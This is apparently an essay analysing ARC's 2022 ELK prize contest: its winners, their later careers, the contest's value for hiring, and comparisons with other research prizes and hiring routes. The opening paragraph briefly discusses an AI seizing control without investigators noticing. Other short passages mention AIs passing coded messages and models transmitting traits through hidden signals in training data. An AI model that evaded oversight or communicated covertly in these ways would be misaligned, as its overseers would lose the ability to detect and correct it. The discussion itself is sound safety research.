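Worst-case ELK remains unsolved. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. He also described a difficulty that would remain even if ARC could explain them. Researchers might ask an estimator how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an AI's actions. The estimate should rise sharply when the AI tries to take control, unless the AI can do so without investigators noticing. This is the same problem as the perfect fake image in the vault. To solve it, researchers would have to refer to the causes of their observations, not only to the observations themselves. Christiano described this as philosophical work that ARC still had to do.

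## Where the awardees went

ARC visibly used few ideas from the contest in its later work, but the contest could still have helped it find researchers. ARC had two researchers when it opened the contest. By June 2023 its permanent theory team had three, and the newcomer, Jacob Hilton, had won money in the first round. This is the clearest connection between the contest and a research job at ARC. It is much harder to say whether Hilton got the job because of the contest, or whether the contest changed what any of the other awardees did.

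### Who won

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that eight people won a total of $70,000 in the first round, but its list has only seven names. Karnofsky would make eight, so ARC probably counted him even though he was ineligible. Sam Marks won the largest award, $20,000. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Scott Viteri and the anonymous P won $10,000 each, and Maria Shakhova won $5,000. Hilton won $10,000 for his own proposal and shared another $5,000 with Holly Mandel.

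The four retroactive awards, which the Alignment Research Center announced when it opened the contest, were smaller. David Dalrymple received $5,000, Ramana Kumar $3,000, John Maxwell $2,000 and Yonadav Shavit $1,000.

In its final results, the Alignment Research Center grouped names by strategy and did not give individual amounts.

| Strategy | People listed |
|---|---|
| Helping another AI | Hoagy Cunningham, Gary Dunkerley, Gabor Fuisz, Curtis Huebner, Holden Karnofsky, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, James Lucassen, John Maxwell, Edmund Mills, James Payor, Mary Phuong, Andreas Robinson, Stefan Schouten, Carl Shulman, Simon Skade; Victoria Krakovna, Ramana Kumar and Vikrant Varma as a team |
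| Continuity | Sam Marks |
| Reading few activations | Bryan Chen, Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Hilton, Kevin Wang, Maria Shakhova, Thane Ruthenis |
| Compression | Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer as a team; P |
| Causal interventions | Abram Demski |
| Training a series of reporters | Derek Shiller; Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas as a team; Oam Patel |

The table lists 32 different people, but they are not exactly the winners of the 32 prizes. Viteri and Mandel are missing, some people won more than once, and Karnofsky could not accept any money. ARC told P in a comment that it had been inconsistent about listing people under more than one strategy. It also said that a proposal with only an honorable mention belonged in the group about helping another AI, so some others in that group may also have received only honorable mentions.

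Adding Viteri, Mandel, Dalrymple and Shavit brings the total to 36 people. Without Karnofsky, there are 35 awardees, 34 of whom ARC listed by name. ARC did not publish a separate list of the people who received the 24 honorable mentions, and it did not name anyone who won nothing.

### What is known of their careers

In the next table, "unknown" means that a person's position at that time is unconfirmed, not that they had left the field or have no public career record.

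| Awardee | Before January 2022 | Next two years | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Hilton | Probably a researcher at OpenAI | On ARC's permanent theory team by June 2023 | Vice-president of research at ARC |
| Beth Barnes | Unknown | Led ARC Evals as it separated from ARC | Unknown |
| Sam Marks | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but co-wrote AI research in 2025 |
| The other 31 named awardees | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

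Barnes, who had entered with Nate Thomas, led ARC Evals when it became a separate organization, according to Longterm Wiki's *Personnel*. ARC Evals began as a project inside ARC and is now called METR, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*. METR tests what AI models can do.

Marks co-wrote a 2025 paper with seven others on how language models pass on behavioral traits through hidden signals in training data. Hilton was also a co-author, according to the *Jacob Hilton* page in the bibliography dblp. The paper shows that Marks was doing research relevant to AI safety three years after the contest, but not where he worked or how he came to that research.

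If Marks counts, at least 3 of the 35 awardees (9%) went on to work in alignment or a closely related part of AI safety. At least two of the seven first-round awardees (29%) did, Hilton and Marks. These percentages are minimums, not estimates, because few of the awardees' careers are confirmed. The evidence is also consistent with a share near 100% for either group.

The two first-round awardees with confirmed later work, Marks ($20,000) and Hilton ($10,000), received 43% of the $70,000, not counting Hilton's share of the joint award. This could mean that ARC's judgment of a proposal was some indication of its author's ability as a researcher, or that people with successful research careers are easier to trace.

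### Who was already involved

ARC hoped to reach people who had ruled themselves out of alignment research, so it matters how many awardees were new to the subject. At least five had worked through the long, technical ELK report and responded to it within three weeks, over the holidays, before there was a contest. Dalrymple, Kumar, Maxwell and Shavit had sent in the proposals that won retroactive awards, and Viteri had posted the comment that helped Dalrymple with his.

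So the contest did not introduce these five people to ARC's work, though it's possible that none of them had a job in alignment. They and Hilton, who was writing about alignment at the time, make up 6 of the 11 people who won first-round or retroactive awards.

The timetable probably also favored people who knew the subject. Entrants had 11 days between the announcement and the first cut-off. A newcomer with a full-time job would have struggled to find the 30 hours in Xu's benchmark in that time, while someone who already knew the subject needed far fewer. Of the 25 people who entered in time, ARC thought eight, including Karnofsky, had written something worth a prize. That is nearly a third, which would be surprising if most entrants had been beginners.

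The awardees from the second half of the contest had another month, so more of them may have been newcomers. It is unknown how many were students or worked in other fields.

A prize can favor people with free time as well as people with experience. A member of the LessWrong team noticed this in an earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize. As far as they could see, everyone who had won one of its 16 awards either worked on alignment full time or had financial support that left them free to do so. The team member had not entered because they expected to need about a month. A participant replied that they had developed their entry in their spare time, while doing research on molecule design and finishing coursework. The ELK contest required less time. Cotra estimated that a proposal with an even chance of winning would take 20 hours, or a few weekends.

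Sorting people into insiders and outsiders is not enough, as Karnofsky's case shows. He was an outsider by training but had direct access to the report's authors, which a public record of degrees and jobs would not show.

### Jacob Hilton

Hilton has a doctorate in set theory, a branch of pure mathematics, from the University of Leeds. Before ARC, he worked at OpenAI on training models from human feedback, on how their performance changes with scale, and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. MATS's short biography *Jacob Hilton* gives these facts but no dates for either job.

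On 17 January 2022, three days after the first-round cut-off, Hilton posted *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* on LessWrong. In August he posted *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, and in October a paper on reward models with Leo Gao and John Schulman. His first post about ARC came on 12 June 2023, when he, Christiano and Xu announced that it was hiring. The notice listed the three of them as the permanent members of ARC's theory team.

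Hilton was probably at OpenAI when he entered the contest, and he had joined ARC by June 2023. If he was still at OpenAI when he wrote about misconceptions about the company, he joined ARC about 7 to 17 months after it announced his awards. The posts don't establish when he started at ARC, because researchers often publish work after leaving the place where they did it.

By May 2026 Hilton was ARC's executive director. Christiano returned to take over that job later in the year and wrote that Hilton was staying as vice-president of research. ARC lists both among its five full-time researchers.

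MATS's biography and ARC's team page don't mention the contest, and none of the posts listed on Hilton's LessWrong profile has a title about it. Without a statement from Hilton or ARC, the case for a causal link rests only on plausibility.

The contest arguably helped. Most of what Hilton published in 2022 was about real language models, and much of it depended on experiments, whereas ARC worked with pen and paper. His two successful proposals were direct evidence that he could do ARC's kind of work, evidence ARC would not have found in a paper on reward models. The contest also let Hilton find out without much commitment whether he liked that work, which he might have wanted to know before leaving a good job at OpenAI.

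But ARC had other ways to find him. Christiano had led OpenAI's language-model alignment team and the research behind an early paper on learning from human preferences, a subject Hilton also worked on. The two may well have known each other, or at least each other's work. Hilton was also an obvious candidate on paper, because ARC's first job notice had mentioned experience in proving theorems and his doctorate had given him that experience. He had not ruled himself out of the field, either. His LessWrong profile includes a 2017 post on algorithmic probability, a mathematical theory of prediction, and his January 2022 post was about using truthful language models as practice for aligning more capable AI.

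The delay is also slight evidence against the simple story that the contest led directly to Hilton's hiring. ARC wanted to hire in early 2022. It later updated its EA Forum job notice, *ARC is hiring alignment theory researchers*, to say that it had finished that hiring round but would still accept applications at any time. If Hilton joined in late 2022 or in 2023, he probably came after the round that the contest was meant to support. He could have applied later, or ARC could have invited him.

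The contest may well have made ARC more confident about hiring Hilton. It is much less likely to have drawn him into alignment research, since he was already doing it.

### ARC's other researchers

Most of the awardees' careers are unconfirmed, but ARC's staff can be checked against the contest announcements. Besides Christiano and Hilton, the full-time researchers on ARC's 2026 team page are Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. None of the three is among the 36 people named in the announcements.

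Winer was a physics postdoc, according to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*. Eric Neyman first came to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as an intern in 2022, after it advertised internships on the day the contest opened. ARC also names a former researcher, David Matolcsi, and several visitors and collaborators, including George Robinson, Zihao Chen and Michael Sklar. They aren't on the prize lists either.

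| ARC researcher | Known contest award | What is known of the route to ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Xu | None; he helped run the contest | Joined before it opened |
| Jacob Hilton | $10,000, and $5,000 with Holly Mandel | Came from OpenAI by June 2023 |
| Eric Neyman | None | Intern in 2022 |
| Mike Winer | None | Physics postdoc |
| Victor Lecomte | None | Unknown |
| Wilson Wu | None | Unknown |
| David Matolcsi | None | Unknown |

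Of the six researchers here who arrived after the contest opened, Hilton is the only one with a known award. Any of the other five could have entered without winning. Probably about 164 people took part, so well over 100 of them are not on any list. Someone could also have decided to apply after reading the ELK report, without entering the contest.

Barnes is a second awardee who had a role at ARC, but the work was different. ARC Evals tested existing AI models, while contest entrants invented training methods and looked for hypothetical cases where those methods would fail. A good proposal would therefore have been weaker evidence of ability to test models than of ability to work on the theory team.

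Two of the 35 awardees, or about 6%, are known to have worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC had only one or two research positions to fill in early 2022 and paused hiring in January 2024, so it could have hired only a few awardees, however strong they were. The low figure is therefore not a sign that the others were poor candidates.

Nor is it remarkable that one of ARC's researchers had won an award. Few people want to do theoretical alignment research, and many of those who did in early 2022 must have read the ELK report. Suppose 100 people were plausible candidates for ARC over the next few years and 15 of them had won something. If ARC had ignored the contest completely and picked four of them at random, the chance of hiring at least one awardee would have been:

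1 − 0.85⁴ ≈ 48%

The 100 and the 15 are invented. But with any similar figures, chance alone would produce about one awardee among four hires, so a single awardee can't show that ARC used the contest to choose whom to hire.

### Selecting people and changing their path

If every awardee were working in alignment in 2026, that would show that ARC was good at recognizing people who would stay in the field, but not that the contest had put them there. Knowing the contest's effect on one person would require comparing their career with the one they would have had without the contest, which nobody can observe.

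Choosing good entries can give the awardees an impressive record even if the contest has no effect on what they do next. In an invented example, 160 people enter, half of them already on their way to a career in alignment, and the contest changes nobody's plans. ARC gives awards to 28 of the 80 already on their way, who tend to write better proposals, and to 7 of the other 80.

| | Awardees | Others |
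|---|---|---|
| Already heading for alignment | 28 | 52 |
| Heading elsewhere | 7 | 73 |
| Share later in alignment | 80% | 42% |

Awardees end up in the field almost twice as often as the other entrants, purely because of whom ARC picked. Comparing awardees with the general public or with all computer science graduates would be even more misleading, because hardly any of those people would have entered an alignment contest.

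The prize could still help ARC decide whom to interview, even if the people it found were going to work in alignment anyway. The field as a whole gains less. When a researcher moves from one alignment job to another, as Hilton did, the number of people working on the problem stays the same, so the move helps the field only if the researcher is more useful in the new job.

The awardees' careers could also understate the contest's effect, because it may have influenced people who won nothing. The participant who persuaded a friend to come to Berkeley to work on ELK is one example. Someone whose entry failed might still have learned enough to apply for a different job. Others may have concluded from a few bad weeks that theoretical research was not for them, which would be useful if they were right but a loss if not.

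### Comparing prizes with honorable mentions

People who received honorable mentions are a better comparison group than people who won nothing, because ARC thought their proposals were good too. The difference between a prize and an honorable mention was also sometimes small. For example, two people of similar ability who both proposed helping another AI could have received different awards because only one happened to think of blocking simple coded messages.

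If those two groups later had different careers, the prize might be the reason. A prizewinner received at least $5,000 instead of $1,000 and a stronger credential to show an employer. Some would have used the money to take time off work, and some might have gained the confidence to apply for a research job.

ARC would first have to say who received the honorable mentions. It would also have to decide how to treat people like P, who received both a prize and an honorable mention.

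Even with complete records, the groups would be too small. There were 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions. Suppose, generously, that each went to a different person, and that 70% of the prizewinners and 50% of the others were working in alignment two years later. The standard error of the 20-point difference would be:

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 32 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 24) ≈ 0.13

A 95% confidence interval would therefore run from about −6 to +46 points, which is consistent with the prize having a large effect on people's careers or no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points, a study would need about 90 people in each group. To detect a difference between 70% and 60%, it would need about 350 in each group.

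Comparing only the closest cases would make the two groups more alike but also smaller. With ten people in each group, the interval would extend about 42 percentage points either way.

Even with a larger sample, comparing the two groups could not reveal the effect of holding the contest, which is what matters for deciding whether to hold another. Everyone in both groups had read the report, written a good proposal and received some recognition from ARC, so the comparison could reveal only the effect of a prize over an honorable mention. To measure the effect of the contest, ARC would need to know what similar people did when they never heard of it, or when they had only the report to work from.

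### Asking the awardees

With so few awardees, ARC would probably learn more by asking them directly. Dalrymple estimated that he would have been half as likely to have his idea without Viteri's comment. Awardees could similarly estimate the chance that they would be working in alignment today with and without the contest.

Here is how the answers might add up for the 35 awardees, again with invented figures:

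- 25 people give the same chance either way, and add nothing
- 8 people say the contest raised their chance by 10 percentage points, which adds 0.8 of a career
- 2 people say it raised their chance by 50 points, which adds 1 career

The total is 1.8 additional careers in alignment, and the two people whose plans changed most account for more than half of it. Those two might be newcomers who won modest awards and would be easy to overlook in a list of prizewinners.

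The estimates would be rough, because people who won money may feel grateful to the contest, and people who did well afterwards may prefer to think they would have managed without it. ARC could reduce the effect of gratitude by asking someone else to run the survey. It could also check the answers against what people wrote about their plans before January 2022, such as job applications or posts like Hilton's. Finally, it could ask the same questions of entrants who won nothing, since it should know who they are from their emailed proposals.

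## Other ways ARC and other funders have looked for researchers

Christiano had already tried paying strangers for alignment research. From 2017 to 2019 he funded the AI Alignment Prize, which rewarded good recent work on any part of the subject. He ran it with Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev. In the first round, from 3 November to 31 December 2017, they received over 40 entries, far more than they had hoped for, and gave out $15,000 instead of the planned $5,000.

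### Why entries to the AI Alignment Prize fell

The organizers held three more rounds, and interest collapsed after the second.

| Round | Entries | People rewarded | Prize money | Money per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The average entry earned more each round, so worse odds can't explain the decline. By the fourth round, it earned more than the roughly $1,390 that the average ELK proposal earned in 2022. But entrants could not know how few rivals they would have, and an entry could take much longer to write than an ELK proposal. The LessWrong team member who expected to need a month would have earned about $12.50 an hour at the fourth round's average, compared with about $70 an hour for an average ELK proposal that took 20 hours.

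Some participants blamed the choice of winners. One wrote that most of the money seemed to go to established people for work they would have done anyway, so entering no longer seemed worthwhile. Another guessed that about 30 newcomers had tried early on and given up when they saw how polished the winning entries were. This participant had felt the same way in the second round, and would probably have stopped if the prize had been their only reason to do the work.

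One researcher, however, said that without the prize they would probably not have written an essay setting out their research agenda, or would have written it much later. The entrant who worked in their spare time is a less clear case, because much of their work had another purpose. They had developed their idea for an application to a research center and then extended it for a statistics project.

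A defender of the prize accepted that paying top researchers for work they would have done anyway wastes money at first, but argued that promising newcomers might need more than a year of reliable prizes before they put in the effort to compete. Funders should therefore promise several rounds in advance, the defender argued. The organizers announced rounds one at a time, so they never tested this properly. Still, the prize lasted for more than a year, and the number of entries fell.

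One of the organizers thought the prize offered too little money and prestige and was no longer novel. This organizer doubted that ten times as much money would help, because it would mostly attract bad entries. Judging also took up a lot of the organizers' time. After reading the comments, this organizer concluded that a prize for the best work was probably not the best use of the money, and that beginners needed small, gradual rewards, perhaps a flat payment for studying or mentoring, more than a competition.

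### What was different in 2022

Several of the ELK contest's rules address these complaints, though ARC did not present the contest as a response to them. The contest posed a single problem, which ARC had published only three weeks earlier, so hardly anyone could submit work they would have done anyway, and newcomers did not have to find their own topic.

To win the $5,000 prize, an entrant had to defeat ARC's existing counterexamples. A professional's excellent proposal therefore didn't take a prize away from a beginner, although it could lead ARC to post a new counterexample that the beginner then had to address. The published strategies and counterexamples also showed people what a good entry looked like. A good entry could be a rough algorithm in a Google document, which is less intimidating than a finished essay. The $1,000 honorable mentions were close to the small rewards the organizer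 had wanted for beginners.

These rules made sure that the work was new, but at least six of the eleven early awardees already knew the subject. ARC held the contest only once, so the 197 proposals don't show that it could have attracted as many a second time. The AI Alignment Prize had also looked like a success after one round.

### Paying students to explain research

In 2022, EA Berkeley, a student group at the University of California, ran a contest that paid students to write distillations, which are clear explanations of existing research. The organizers counted 48 entries after removing duplicates, from students at 26 universities. Besides the first and second prizes, they gave another $5,250 in six awards of $500 and nine of $250.

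Two of the five judges, all of whom worked on alignment, scored each entry for depth of understanding, clarity, originality and several other qualities. To correct for strict and lenient judges, the organizers divided each score by that judge's average, so a 50 from a judge who averaged 40 became 1.25. Luck still played some part, as one entry won $500 because of a mistake in recording the scores.

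The contest took little time to run. The main organizer spent 60 to 80 hours on it and other people spent about 70 hours in total, or roughly three hours per entry, including advertising. Most of the Berkeley entrants had had no contact with the group before, though there were only five of them.

A distillation shows whether someone can understand a paper and find its important part, but not whether they can come up with new ideas. John Wentworth, whose call for more distillations had inspired the contest, judged the winner to be at about the right level for the SERI MATS mentoring program. The organizer took this as a sign that the contest could identify research talent, though it was only Wentworth's opinion of a single winner.

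Second place went to Gabriel Wu of Harvard, for explaining a paper on how adding the same faint pattern to different images can make an image classifier mislabel most of them. A forum index of ARC posts lists Gabriel Wu as the author of "Low Probability Estimation in Language Models", which ARC published on its own site in October 2024. If this is the same person, Wu did some work with ARC after the contest. Wu is not one of ARC's full-time researchers, and more than two years passed between the contest and the post, so the prize may have had nothing to do with that work. The case is still a useful comparison for Jacob Hilton's, because a much cheaper contest, which ARC did not run, also rewarded someone who went on to do ARC's kind of research.

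### How ARC hired after 2022

For its next hiring round, in 2023, ARC took applications instead of running another contest. Applicants took a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, had a half-hour non-technical call and then spent a day on site. ARC told a reader that the puzzles were generally easier than olympiad problems and were only one of several signals. It was looking for research ability, which it called very hard to assess. It had no fixed number of jobs and planned to hire more people if the applicants were stronger.

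The 2023 notice also offered visiting posts of one to three months, which let ARC see how someone worked before offering a permanent job. ARC thought it could hire people permanently straight away only if they had a clear research record. It expected to invite around half of its visitors to stay. Team members typically worked alone on a research problem and checked in with an adviser about twice a week.

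ARC paused hiring in January 2024 and expected to start again in the second half of the year. It was hiring again by November 2025, when *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) invited readers to apply. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano expected ARC to grow rapidly and to open another hiring round for researchers within months. He was also looking for someone to automate as much of ARC's work as possible with AI.

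By late 2026, researchers normally joined the Alignment Research Center (ARC) by first taking a visiting position. ARC offers these positions all year, usually for 10 weeks, and most of its team joined through them. People who apply directly for a permanent job face significantly higher requirements. ARC's team page lists five full-time researchers, including its founder, so if "most" refers to this group, at least three of the other four began as visitors.

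ARC can also get to know people through MATS, where Hilton and Wilson Wu, another of the five, are mentors, according to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*. A mentor can see how someone does research before either of them has to consider a job.

ARC's preference for visitors fits the change in its research. Much of the work in 2023 lay between precise mathematics and informal questions, and part of the job was breaking vague problems into manageable pieces. A contest can't easily test that skill, because the organizer has to state the problem clearly before anyone can enter. ARC said its two matrix problems were better suited to prizes than most of its work because they were unusually difficult, self-contained and well-posed.

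In *Prizes for matrix completion problems* (2023), Christiano offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two problems. An entrant could win with a fast algorithm or with an argument that no such algorithm exists. When nobody fully solved the problems, ARC dropped the mathematical property that had led to them and looked for a weaker one. The contest was part of ARC's research, and ARC gave no sign of using it to find staff.

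### The open prize of 2026

ARC returned to open prizes on a larger scale with the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which it runs with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning contests. Entrants write a program that reads the weights of a random neural network and estimates the network's average output using a limited amount of computation. The grader compares this estimate with the average from a very large number of sample runs. For the final ranking, AIcrowd planned to run each team's chosen program on unseen networks, so that entrants could not tune their programs to the test.

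The first phase offered $50,000 in prizes and the second $100,000, of which $80,000 was for the three best scores and $20,000 for the idea that most advanced ARC's research. Entries for the second phase closed on 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, and an entrant's message there gives 15 November as the date for announcing the winners.

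ARC gave two main reasons for the contest. It was confident that other people could improve its algorithms, and it wanted to find out how far large language models could get on a problem with a clear score. Recruiting was not one of the main reasons. ARC added that its previous prizes had been either "more pedagogical" or less central to its agenda. It did not say which prize was which, but "more pedagogical" fits the ELK contest much better than the matrix problems. If ARC meant ELK, the remark is good evidence that teaching was a real aim of that contest and not just a way to advertise jobs, although ARC made it four years afterward.

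With automatic scoring, ARC's researchers don't have to read every entry, which was the main burden of the 2022 contest. In the first phase, ARC allowed each team 50 submissions a day, which would have been impractical if people had to judge them. The drawback is that programs can score well without using the kind of method ARC wants. The best programs in the first phase tended to use variations of sampling, which ARC hopes to replace. ARC then made the networks wider and shallower to give its preferred methods a better chance.

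An employer can also learn less about an entrant from a high score. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC encourages the use of language models and cares about the quality of an idea however the entrant obtained it. That makes sense for a contest meant to produce research, but an employer would have to judge the entrant from the technical write-up, where ARC asks people to say how much a language model wrote and which explanations they have not checked. A new ELK contest would have the same problem. In 2022 a careful proposal was decent evidence that its author could reason in ARC's way, but a language model could now do much of that reasoning for them.

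### What each route reveals about a candidate

| Route | What the organizer can observe | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| ELK contest | A proposal and sometimes the author's replies to objections | Prizes and researchers' reading time |
| Distillation contest | How well a student understands and explains a paper | Small prizes and about three hours of work per entry |
| ARC's 2023 application process | Puzzle answers, a short call and a day on site | Staff time for each candidate |
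| Visiting post | About 10 weeks of research | Pay and supervision for each visitor |
| White-Box Estimation Challenge | A program's accuracy and sometimes a write-up | Prizes and a reliable automatic grader |

A visiting post gives ARC much better evidence about a candidate than a contest does. Over 10 weeks, ARC can see whether someone chooses sensible subproblems, notices their own mistakes and recovers from a bad idea. An ELK proposal shows one idea that worked fairly well and leaves out the failed ones.

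But ARC can supervise only a few visitors at a time, and each has to apply first. The contest reached people who would not have applied for anything, including some who doubted they were good enough. ARC could therefore use a contest to find people worth inviting and a visit to decide whether to hire them. ARC also offered internships in 2022, but it did not formally link them to the contest.

### The cost per hire

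ARC spent $274,000 on prizes, when it was advertising salaries of $150,000 to $400,000 a year. The researchers' time has to be added to that. Suppose Christiano and Xu spent two hours on each proposal, including replies and the write-up, and that their time cost $137.50 an hour, which is the middle of the salary range:

197 × 2 hours × $137.50 ≈ $54,000

$274,000 + $54,000 = $328,000

On this assumption, judging took 394 hours, more than half of two people's working time in the nine weeks between the announcement and the results. For an organization with two researchers, the lost research may have mattered more than the $54,000.

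The cost per hire depends mostly on how many people ARC would not have hired without the contest. Two awardees, Hilton and Beth Barnes, later had roles at ARC. The last column assumes that a third of the contest's purpose was hiring and the rest was teaching and research.

| Assumption | Extra hires | Cost per hire | Cost if hiring was a third of the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC hired both because of the contest | 2 | $164,000 | $55,000 |
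| ARC hired only Hilton because of it | 1 | $328,000 | $109,000 |
| There is a 25% chance that it hired Hilton because of it | 0.25 on average | $1.3 million | $437,000 |
| ARC would have hired both anyway | 0 | No extra hire | No extra hire |

The third row seems the most realistic, since ARC could easily have found Hilton without the contest.

A similar estimate is possible for visitors. If ARC still paid the $15,000 a month that it offered interns in 2022, a 10-week visit would cost about $35,000. Five hours of supervision a week would add about $7,000. If half the visitors stay, as ARC expected in 2023, the cost of each permanent hire is:

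($35,000 + $7,000) ÷ 0.5 = $84,000

This leaves out the cost of finding and screening the visitors, and ARC might have hired some of them without a visit. But visitors also do useful research during their stay. Even if the contest deserves full credit for one hire, it was as good value for money as the visiting posts only if its teaching and research were worth about $244,000 to ARC.
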